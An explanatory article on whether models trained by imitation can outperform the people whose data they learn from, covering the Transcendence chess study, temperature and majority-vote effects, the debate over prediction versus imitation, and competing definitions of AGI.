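# Whether AI models trained on human data can outperform the people who produced it, and whether that is evidence of AGI

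## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, computer code or moves in a game. Developers make them by collecting a large body of material that people produced and adjusting the program until its output follows the same patterns. Such a program often does worse than the people it copies. Sometimes it outscores all of them, even though one might expect it to do about as well as they do and no better.

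Chess is a small, clean example. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on games between people rated no higher than 1000 on Lichess, a free chess website, and the model played at around 1500. It was given only the moves and the result of each game, without the rules or any labels for good and bad moves.

A result like this raises two separate questions. One is whether, and how, a model can beat the people it learned from. The other is whether beating them is evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that is competent across many kinds of task at about human level or above. The chess model is rated about 500 points above the people it copied, but it can only play chess. Zhang and colleagues state that the effect they found is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

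A model's sources are the people, or in some experiments the simulated people, whose output goes into its training data. Research papers usually call them "experts", which can mislead because the experts in the chess study were fairly weak players.

### Training by imitation

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The chess model used single characters and read each game as a line of notation, beginning with something like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In training by next-token prediction, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. To generate text, or a chess move, the software picks a token according to the probabilities,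 adds it to the line and repeats.

The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit what the sources did. For each thing the sources did in a given situation, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, flip the sign, and average the results according to how often the sources did each thing. In symbols:

$$H(\bar f, f) = -\sum_y \bar f(y\mid x)\,\log f(y\mid x)$$

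Here *x* is the situation (the game so far), *y* is a possible continuation, $\bar f(y\mid x)$ is the share of the sources' continuations of *x* that are *y*, and $f(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for *y*. Training minimizes the average loss over all the situations in the data, which is lowest when $f$ equals $\bar f$.

Suppose 60 percent of the players in the data make a good move in some position and 40 percent make a blunder. A model that also splits its probability 60 to 40 has a loss of 0.67 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the good move a probability of 90 percent has a loss of 0.98. The second model plays this position much better than the people do, but it scores worse in training because its loss is higher.

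### Reward and temperature

People want a chess model to play good moves, which calls for a different measure, the reward. It measures how good an output is on the task, regardless of whether any source would have produced it. On an exam, the reward might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For chess, Zhang and colleagues used the chance of winning estimated by Stockfish, a strong chess program. If the good move in the example earns 1 and the blunder 0, the 60/40 model has an expected reward of 0.6 and the 90/10 model has 0.9, so reward and loss rank the two models in opposite orders.

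Much of the puzzle comes from the gap between how a model is trained and how it is tested. Imitation training fits the model to the data without using reward, while the people who test the model look at reward and rarely care how closely it resembles anybody. The two measures agree well enough when the people who produced the data nearly always do the right thing. They differ when those people make mistakes, because an accurate copy includes the mistakes.

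Chatbot developers usually train their models further after imitation. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure adjusts it according to the reward each attempt receives. Zhang and colleagues leave out such stages to study what imitation can do alone.

One more setting matters, and it comes into play only after training. Temperature controls how strongly the software favors the model's most probable outputs. In the usual form, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

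$$f_\tau(y\mid x) = \frac{f(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} f(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1.0, the probabilities don't change, and the model plays the good move 60 percent of the time, as its sources did. This rises to 69 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, with the probabilities inside an exponential, but in both versions the probability of the most likely output approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. Their chess model outplayed its sources only at low temperatures, and it reached its rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

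Lowering the temperature makes the model choose its most probable move more often, regardless of the move's reward. If the blunder had been the move with 60 percent probability, a low temperature would have made the model blunder nearly every time.

### Better than whom?

"Better than the humans" can mean at least three things. A model may outperform the average person who produced its training data, the best of those people, or all of them with their knowledge combined. The third is much harder, because a lawyer and a cryptographer together can answer questions that neither could answer alone. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model learns to mimic a group of people, never any one person. So it is not very surprising if a chatbot can talk competently about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, although hardly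 any individual could.

Whether a model outperforms people can depend on which of these yardsticks is used. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams of outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The average team solved 19 percent and the best about 26 percent. Together, the eight teams solved about 35 percent, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent, more than the average team but less than the best team or all eight combined.

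The margins are small, since on 23 problems 22 percent is five right answers and 26 percent is six. The combined figure also favors the humans, as Epoch AI concedes, because eight teams had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. These teams also weren't the source of the model's training data, so the contest doesn't show whether o4-mini beat the people who were. o4-mini is an old model now, but a headline that reads "AI beats mathematicians" still needs to specify which of the three yardsticks it uses.

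### The definition of transcendence

Zhang and colleagues chose the middle yardstick. A model achieves transcendence when its expected reward is higher than that of the best single source:

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) > \max_i R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

In this formula, $\hat f$ is the trained model and $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ are the sources. $R_{\text{test}}$ is the average reward over a test distribution, which is a set of questions together with how often each kind comes up. The reward for each question is what the model or person would earn on it on average. The formal version is idealized, since it assumes that the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern in it.

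Both the task and the mix of questions are part of the claim. In an invented example, two sources, a lawyer and a cryptographer, take an exam alongside a model trained on data from both, and each is scored by the percentage of correct answers.

| | Law questions | Cryptography questions | Exam with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Cryptographer | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Average source | 60 | 50 | 55 |
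| Each question to whoever knows the subject | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Model | 70 | 70 | 70 |

On the mixed exam the model transcends its sources, scoring 70 against 60 for the better of the two. It scores lower than the lawyer on law alone and lower than the cryptographer on cryptography alone. On the mixed exam it also scores 20 points less than the pair would if they divided the questions between them. The same model can therefore transcend its sources on one test and not on another, so anyone who reports that a model has done so has to say on which test. A broad test makes it easier, because no single person is good at all of it.

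The definition also sets no minimum for how good the sources must be, so a chess model can meet it and still lose to many hobby players. A model that equaled the best person in every field, but never did better, would fail the definition on any test confined to one field, yet it would be a very strong candidate for AGI. Transcendence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

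### Narrow performance and general capability

Narrow performance is high skill at one task or family of tasks, and does not imply skill at others. General capability is competence across many kinds of task, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats level and generality as independent. He cites the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as the opposite, since they were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework also grades depth of performance separately from breadth.

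People often conflate the two dimensions in ordinary talk. According to Musser, a small group of researchers in the 1990s used the term AGI for their effort to build thinking machines, an idea the rest of the field found embarrassing. They expected machines to pass the human level at some point but attached no special importance to that point. Many people now use the term for something closer to superhuman intelligence, which makes it easy to take any superhuman score as a step toward AGI, even one from a system as narrow as the calculator.

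### Definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI, but the 2018 wording remains the usual reference point.

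Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two requirements in the Charter's definition of AGI: the system must be capable across different kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing each step. A third requirement is that the system must outperform humans, not just match them. The Charter does not say which humans, so it leaves open which of the three yardsticks applies. Outperforming the average accountant, the best accountant and the whole accounting profession are very different achievements.

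Other definitions settle that point differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the breadth and proficiency of one well-educated adult, and explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, asks whether a system can learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently. Some critics think comparing AI with humans is a mistake. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ widely and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful sense.

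These thresholds differ enough that a result can meet one and miss another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone earns billions and is not generally intelligent. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people bought it and still fail the well-educated-adult test. The profit definition seems to have lapsed. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

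Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared definitions of AGI more systematically by applying them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under definitions that consider only task performance, but not under those based on a ladder of capabilities, a full psychometric profile or the learning of new skills. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labor. One person chose the definitions and scored them all, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve some caution and a few may have changed since. The disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss because they measure different things.

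Astra is a more recent case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7 percent with the standard set-up. With the first kind of software, it also needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96 percent of levels. That meets a human standard of efficiency on these games, but not ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire, and the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have little bearing on the Charter's definition because solving them is not paid work. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, is more relevant, but Business Standard gives no human score for comparison.

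How much it matters that a model outperforms its sources also depends on the definition of AGI. Under the Charter's definition, a model that beats its sources at paid work has made direct progress, provided it can do the work unsupervised. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it gets no extra credit, because each of the ten abilities counts for at most a tenth of the total. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so beating every living mathematician would not have raised its overall score of 57 percent. Under ARC Prize's definition, the score matters less than how much practice the model needed to reach it.

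## Whether copying people limits a model to their level

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained only to copy people cannot outperform the best of them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human ability sets no limit on a model with the same training objective, because predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. The two arguments are compatible because the proof concerns how well the model performs, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns how much ability prediction can take.

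### A perfect copy scores the average

The proof needs two facts, one about the loss and one about the reward. The loss is lowest when the model matches its sources, because it splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar f, f) = H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)$$

The first part measures how much the sources vary in what they do, and training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the sources' exactly and positive otherwise, so the idealized model ends up with $\hat f = \bar f$. If there are *k* sources and each is equally likely to respond to any input, $\bar f$ is their plain average:

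$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

The fact about reward is that it is linear in the probabilities. To find a model's expected reward, multiply the probability of each output by the reward for that output and add up the results. Averaging several sets of probabilities therefore averages their rewards too:

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{\text{test}}(f_i) \le \max_i R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

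An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat the best source. This is Proposition 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

Suppose three chess players face a position with one right move, which earns a reward of 1, and one blunder, which earns 0. They choose the right move with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If each player supplies a third of the data, the right move makes up (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.5 of it. A model that learns to match the data plays the right move half the time, as often as the middle player and less often than the best one. Adding a fourth player who never blunders, with all four supplying equal shares, would raise the model to 0.625, still far below the new player's 1.

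A model that perfectly imitates a group of players plays as if it picked one of them at random before each move and then moved as that player would. On average, this can't do better than letting the best player make every move, and it does equally well only if all the players are equally good.

So the proof sets a lower limit than the saying that a student cannot surpass the teacher. A perfect copy of many people scores their average, which can be well below the best of them. In the invented exam with a lawyer and a cryptographer, such a copy would score 55, less than the cryptographer's 60. The model that scored 70 must have done something other than copy them. More data from the same people or a bigger model would only bring a copy's score closer to their average.

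### What the proof assumes

The software must pick outputs at a temperature of 1. This condition matters a lot because the chess model beat its sources only at low temperatures.

The proof also requires every source to be equally likely to respond to every input, but in practice lawyers, for example, write most of the text about law. A model that copies real text faithfully therefore gives more weight to people who know the subject, and Zhang and colleagues accept that transcendence may then be possible even without changing the temperature.

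The proof also assumes that all the sources face the same mix of inputs and that every input has some chance of appearing in training. The second assumption doesn't hold in practice for chess. Zhang and colleagues point out that the data are unlikely to cover the possible games fully after about move 15, because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. In a position that no source has faced, the model has no move to copy and has to extrapolate from similar positions. The proof doesn't cover how well it will do that.

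Real models copy people imperfectly, and an imperfect copy could in principle play better than the average of its sources, like the earlier 90/10 model. But imitation training penalizes that kind of error, and a model that has learned chess badly is more likely to play worse than people than to outplay them.

Proposition 1 therefore holds, but only in a narrow case. Anyone who uses it to argue that a chatbot can't outperform people has to show that the chatbot meets its conditions. Most chatbots don't, if only because their developers later train them with reinforcement learning.

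### Current versions of the ceiling view

Engineers often state the limit without the mathematics. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on a series of training runs, that a model imitating a demonstrator can "at best, become as good as the demonstrator." This is the single-demonstrator case of Proposition 1 (*k* = 1), so it also depends on the temperature.

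The handbook opens with a model that learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert examples. In these examples, a person searched, saw that the results were thin, tried a better query and only then answered. When given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that the examples taught the model what searching looks like, but not when a second search is worthwhile. Verma thinks more examples wouldn't fix this, because no collection could cover every situation the model will meet.

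The model did worse than its demonstrators because it copied them badly on questions it had not seen. A perfect imitator would have searched again as often as they did. A model can fail this way long before it reaches anyone's level, so this example isn't really evidence that copying people limits a model to what they can do.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make a more ambitious version of this claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that on its own it "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks." Their claim allows for some superhuman results, so a chess model that outplays weak amateurs is not a counterexample.

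Silver and Sutton argue that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science will soon run out, and that it doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. A model that imitates human reasoning may also inherit its flaws. They write that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, the belief that natural objects have spirits. A thousand years ago the explanation might have been theistic, and 300 years ago Newtonian. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

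The point about inherited flaws is independent of Proposition 1. I don't expect changing the temperature to correct these flaws, because if every source makes the same mistake, that mistake is also their most common answer.

The point about missing breakthroughs is weaker as it stands, because a model might be able to derive a theorem from its training data even if the theorem isn't in it. Silver and Sutton give their judgment about where progress will come from but don't prove it.

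The "impenetrable ceiling" in their essay is a limit on training in which human judges rate a model's outputs before anyone has seen how those outputs work in practice. The model then can't discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate. Because this limit comes from the reward, a model can reach it without copying people.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky thinks that predicting the next word of every text on the internet plainly keeps getting harder beyond the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves.

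Someone writing such a list might pick 53 and 61, multiply them and write "3233, 53, 61", which takes a minute with a pencil. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 3233 first and has to factor it to predict 53. With a number this small, it could try each prime in turn and succeed on the sixteenth. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a practical amount of time.

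The loss reflects this difference. Suppose the list always gives the smaller prime first. If a model can't factor but has learned that the answer is one of the 16 primes below the square root of 3233, the best it can do is give each one a probability of 1/16. Its loss on that number is the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.8, while a model that factors correctly has a loss of zero. Training therefore favors factoring, even if nobody who wrote the lists could do it. Yudkowsky says that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, obviously won't manage this for large primes. He uses the example to show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the person whose words it predicts.

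Other kinds of text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, so predicting it means predicting the experiment's outcome. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writers also spend hours revising a text that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

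*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a very capable predictor of human writing needs some model of the world as well as of the author, because what people write depends heavily on what is going on around them. It also argues that modeling the world in more detail brings diminishing returns in accuracy, so a model would probably represent an author's immediate surroundings fairly well and distant matters only roughly.

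None of this contradicts Proposition 1. The proof measures a source's skill by what the source writes after a given text. The person who wrote the list always writes 53 after "3233", so by that measure they are perfect at factoring, and a perfect copy can only match them. But the same person might be unable to factor an unfamiliar product of two large primes. Proposition 1 compares the model with the written record, which can be better than anything the people who wrote it could produce from the same starting point. They may have known the answer before they wrote the question, looked it up, or thrown away bad drafts.

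### From a hard task to a capable model

Yudkowsky's post prompted a long dispute, mostly about how much can be concluded from the difficulty of a task. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. He also grants that GPT-4, then the current model, was less intelligent than people in many ways.

One critic replied that the same could be said of human brains, which also do a lot of prediction. Perfectly predicting what one will see and hear is as hard as understanding the whole observable universe. The critic's example was a friend who analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs particle, and so had to predict the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions. On this view, people and language models differ in the data they predict, how they process it and the resources they have, but not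 in the abstract difficulty of their tasks.

The more damaging objection is that we learn little about the model that training produces from knowing that its task allows performance above human level. One analogy from the discussion is a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that trains on it and wins a third of its games has achieved nothing, since random play wins as often.

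A model could easily fail to learn from lists of primes also. They make up a tiny share of the internet, and a model with limited capacity can reduce its loss much more by learning grammar, common facts and the habits of particular kinds of writer. Training rewards a model for factoring only if it finds a way to factor, and for large numbers there may be no method it can learn.

The critics also doubted Yudkowsky's claims about human error. He compares a good predictor to an actress who knows a person so well that she can guess which mistakes they will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays that person, but she isn't as error-prone herself. The comparison holds if the predictor represents the right answer separately from the mistake. But the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it, and a model that does this may have no better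 answer. Random mistakes are nearly impossible to predict individually, so a model with limited resources would gain little from using them to predict such mistakes.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that GPT is best understood as a predictor and would become much smarter than a human in the limit. He then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. For example, a model given a news story with an uncertain outcome could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict how a person would reason about it step by step and use the conclusion that reasoning reaches. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was smarter in some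 ways. He expected AI to transform the world well before models got near the theoretical limit, so the balance between the two methods would remain an empirical question.

Several participants who rejected Yudkowsky's wording accepted the narrower claim that training still rewards better prediction after a model reaches human level. That is enough to refute the argument that a model must stop at human level because humans wrote its data. Measurement is needed to establish whether any model has passed that level, even at prediction.

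### People against models at guessing the next word

Models passed people at predicting text years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where players guessed each token in random passages of web text before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player.

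Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent. The format put people at a disadvantage, because tokens are often fragments of words and the players hadn't studied how the software divides text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change came from removing fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names that models had learned and people hadn't.

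A model's training loss depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, not on whether its top guess is right. So Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of equally likely options. A model that gives equal probability to 16 primes has a perplexity of 16, and lower is better. Nobody can state probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so the 54 participants saw two candidates at a time, one from the real text and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They said how likely each was to be the real one, and the researchers calculated the estimate from 1,640 of these comparisons.

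People again did worse than the small GPT-2 models. This result is less reliable than the other one because it rests on only 120 points in the text, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty. The researchers conclude only that human perplexity is high and that they have no good way to measure it precisely.

The two experiments compare models with readers. The people who wrote the passages knew what came next and would have scored close to 100 percent on their own text. So the models did not outperform the people who produced the text, and the result isn't an example of transcendence.

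Memory explains a good part of the models' advantage. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ..." Readers who know the answer expect "Tupelo", but many don't know it. Models are far more likely to have seen the fact and remembered it. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many.

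Models also have near-perfect access to earlier words in the same text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words a probability close to 1, while people predict them much less accurately. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) reports that a model's predictions became more like the human participants' when the researchers altered its access to earlier words to imitate human forgetting. This is good evidence that memory causes at least the gap on repeated text.

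Better prediction can even make a model less like a human reader. Oh and Linzen report that until about 2022, the models that predicted text most accurately also best predicted how long people spend reading each word. Among newer models, the more accurate ones do worse at this, because they easily predict words that slow people down. But the pattern depends on the measure. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' predictions with the words people supply to complete an unfinished sentence, and finds that larger models match people better.

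*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) cites models' win at this prediction game as a sign that human performance is no upper bound for them, which seems right for prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that the result may reflect how much general knowledge models store, and that a model could predict single tokens very well and still plan badly. For example, knowing where Elvis was born helps a model predict the next word but doesn't help it work out a twenty-step proof.

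### Why a better predictor may not write better

GPT-2 predicted text better than the participants in a study by Shlegeris and colleagues, although people write more coherently than it does. The researchers explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one and spend capacity on details that affect the next token but that no reader would notice.

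A comment on Yudkowsky's post adds that people use "GPT" to mean either the network that calculates probabilities or the complete system that also picks the tokens. The guessing games test only the network, while anyone who asks for an essay or a chess move is using the complete system.

The three chess players show how a superhuman predictor can produce ordinary play. The perfect imitator gives the right move a probability of 0.5, which forecasts this group's play better than most spectators could. But when its moves are sampled at a temperature of 1, it blunders half the time.

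Now suppose a better model can tell from the earlier moves which of the three is playing, and gives the right move a probability of 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4 accordingly. Its average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.680, so it predicts better than before, perhaps better than any person could. But if the three play equally often, it still chooses the right move in half of its games, because it now copies each player's blunders more accurately. To get better play from the same forecast, someone has to stop sampling moves at the predicted probabilities, for instance by always taking the most probable move in positions where most of the players get it right.

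## How a model can beat every one of its sources by averaging out their errors

Weak players usually make different mistakes, so a model that always plays their most common move can avoid most of those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues explain transcendence this way.

In a blog post about their work, Zhang and colleagues describe Ben, who has never played chess, facing Shannon, a decent player rated 1400. A large audience of players rated 1000 wants Ben to win. Before each of his moves, they all shout what they would play, and Ben follows the loudest suggestion. If his queen is under attack, some of them miss it, but more of them notice. Each of them might blunder once or twice in a game of their own, but they seldom blunder on the same move, so Ben plays better than any of them would alone and well enough to challenge Shannon.

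A model trained on these people's games learns a probability for each move based on how often they played it, and at a low temperature the software plays the most probable one. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill denoising". In their simplified version, all the sources face the same mix of inputs, every test input could have come up in training, and a low temperature lets the model beat every source as long as the sources' errors are uncorrelated.

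### A vote among three players

Take the three chess players from the earlier example, but suppose the position offers two bad moves instead of one, and different players find different ones tempting:

| | Right move | Bad move A | Bad move B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest player | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Middle player | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weakest player | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of the three | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

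At a temperature of 1.0, a perfect copy still plays the right move half the time. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability, which gives 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625. This step uses no information about which move is right. After rescaling, the right move has a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.6 for the strongest player. The model overtakes that player at a temperature of about 0.63, and at 0.25 it plays the right move with a probability of 0.89.

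Now suppose the players share a mistake. Together they play one particular blunder half the time, the right move 40 percent of the time and something else 10 percent of the time. The model's chance of playing the right move is 0.40 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.38 at 0.5, 0.29 at 0.25 and 0.10 at 0.1. It falls toward zero as the temperature does, so a model that copies the players faithfully plays better here than one that follows their majority vote.

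The vote picks the right answer only if that answer is more common in the pooled data than any single wrong one, so the condition about uncorrelated errors is only a rule of thumb. Three players who decide independently can each have a 60 percent chance of falling for the same trap, and the trap will then probably win the vote. But the right move can win with much less than half the votes if the bad moves split the rest.

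A model can select the correct move even when it is no source's favorite. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two sources who usually err in opposite directions. In numbers of my choosing, each source plays the correct move with probability 0.45 and a bad move with probability 0.55, but one source's bad move is on the left and the other's is on the right. If each source voted for its favorite, each bad move would get one vote and the correct move would get none. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct move 0.45 and each bad move 0.275, so a low temperature selects the correct move, which neither source would usually choose.

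### The propositions

Zhang and colleagues state these ideas as three propositions. Their version of the temperature formula is:

$$\hat f_\tau(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\hat f(y\mid x)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\hat f(y'\mid x)/\tau\right)}$$

For the three players, this formula gives the right move a probability of 0.39 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.58 at 0.25, compared with 0.50 and 0.89 under the usual formula. So this formula doesn't return the original probabilities at 1.0. The difference doesn't affect the proofs, which depend only on the limit as the temperature approaches zero, and that limit is the same for both formulas.

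The arg-max model always picks the most probable output. By Proposition 2, it beats the best source if and only if the model beats the best source at every temperature from 0 up to and including some temperature between 0 and 1. As the temperature falls, the probability of each output approaches the one that the arg-max model gives it. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it approaches the arg-max model's reward too. If that reward is higher than the best source's, the model must also beat the best source at all temperatures close enough to zero. The converse holds because the range of temperatures includes zero, where the model is the arg-max model.

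This result doesn't show whether any particular model transcends its sources. That depends on whether the most common answers in the data score higher, on average over the test, than the best source does. Low temperature can make the model play worse in some positions, as in the example with the shared blunder, and still help overall if it improves play more in others.

Proposition 3 shows that a crowd isn't necessary. It assumes a single source who gives the best answer except that, with probability ρ, they pick an output completely at random:

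$$f_\rho(y\mid x) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal Y|} + (1-\rho)\,f^*(y\mid x)$$

Here $f^*$ is a perfect player and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible outputs. Suppose there are 20 possible moves, one of them best, and the source is a single person who moves at random 90 percent of the time and otherwise plays the best move. That person plays the best move with probability 0.145, or about one time in seven, and each of the other moves with probability 0.045. A model that learns from many of the person's attempts and always chooses the most common move finds the best move every time.

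Proposition 4 covers several sources who each know one subject perfectly and guess at random on everything else. The test has to include at least two of the subjects, because otherwise one source could already score perfectly. With three sources and ten possible answers to each question, one source knows the answer and the other two guess. The right answer therefore gets a probability of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10) = 0.4, and each wrong answer gets about 0.07. On a test with equal shares of the three subjects, every source scores 40 percent, and so does a model that perfectly copies their mix of answers. With the usual temperature formula, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the model's score to 80 percent, and the score approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero.

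These proofs are correct, but they assume that people who don't know an answer pick one at random, which people rarely do. If the two ignorant sources in the last example had learned the same wrong answer from a textbook, that answer would get a probability of about 0.67 and beat the third source's correct one. A model could avoid this by working out which source to follow on each subject, but that would be skill selection rather than averaging out errors.

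Zhang and colleagues also simulated a more realistic kind of error. Five simulated sources sorted random inputs into ten classes. Each used the correct rule with its own random distortion, so each made its own consistent errors. They trained a simple linear model on 10,000 examples, each labeled by one source chosen at random. The model beat the best source when the sources differed a lot and the temperature was low. But the distortions were independent of one another, and people who have read the same books and had the same teachers may make more similar errors.

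### The chess experiment

To test the theory on human data, Zhang and colleagues trained several transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each had 50 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The data came from about one billion chess games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. The researchers trained ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 only on games by players rated no higher than the number in the model's name.

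The models in effect play blindfold, because a list of moves doesn't show where the pieces stand. They can write illegal moves, and a model that fails to produce a legal move in five attempts loses the game.

Each rating is based on 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. To rate these levels on the Lichess scale, the researchers first had Stockfish play several hundred games there against Maia bots, neural networks that imitate human players of a given rating. The three levels had ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142, with uncertainties of 45 to 59 points. The researchers then rated the models at temperatures from 0.001, which is nearly deterministic, to 1.5, which makes play more random than in the training data.

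ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of around 1500 at the lowest temperature, and ChessFormer 1300 reached about the same, although elsewhere in the paper the researchers put ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Even at 1450, ChessFormer 1000 would be 450 points stronger than the best players it learned from, and under the standard rating formula it should score about 93 percent against them. The uncertainty in the ratings is much too small to explain the gap.

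### Where the improvement comes from

The researchers then looked at individual moves in 100 games between ChessFormer 1000 and the lowest level of Stockfish. For every move the model made at a temperature of 0.001, they sampled 100 moves from it in the same position at a temperature of 1.0. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They also checked how often the model's move was among those Stockfish rated best.

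| Temperature | Average chance of winning (%) | Stockfish's best move (%) | In Stockfish's top three (%) | In Stockfish's top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.80 | 22.6 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| 0.75 | 38.79 | 25.1 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| 0.001 | 39.95 | 29.6 | 54.3 | 66.9 |

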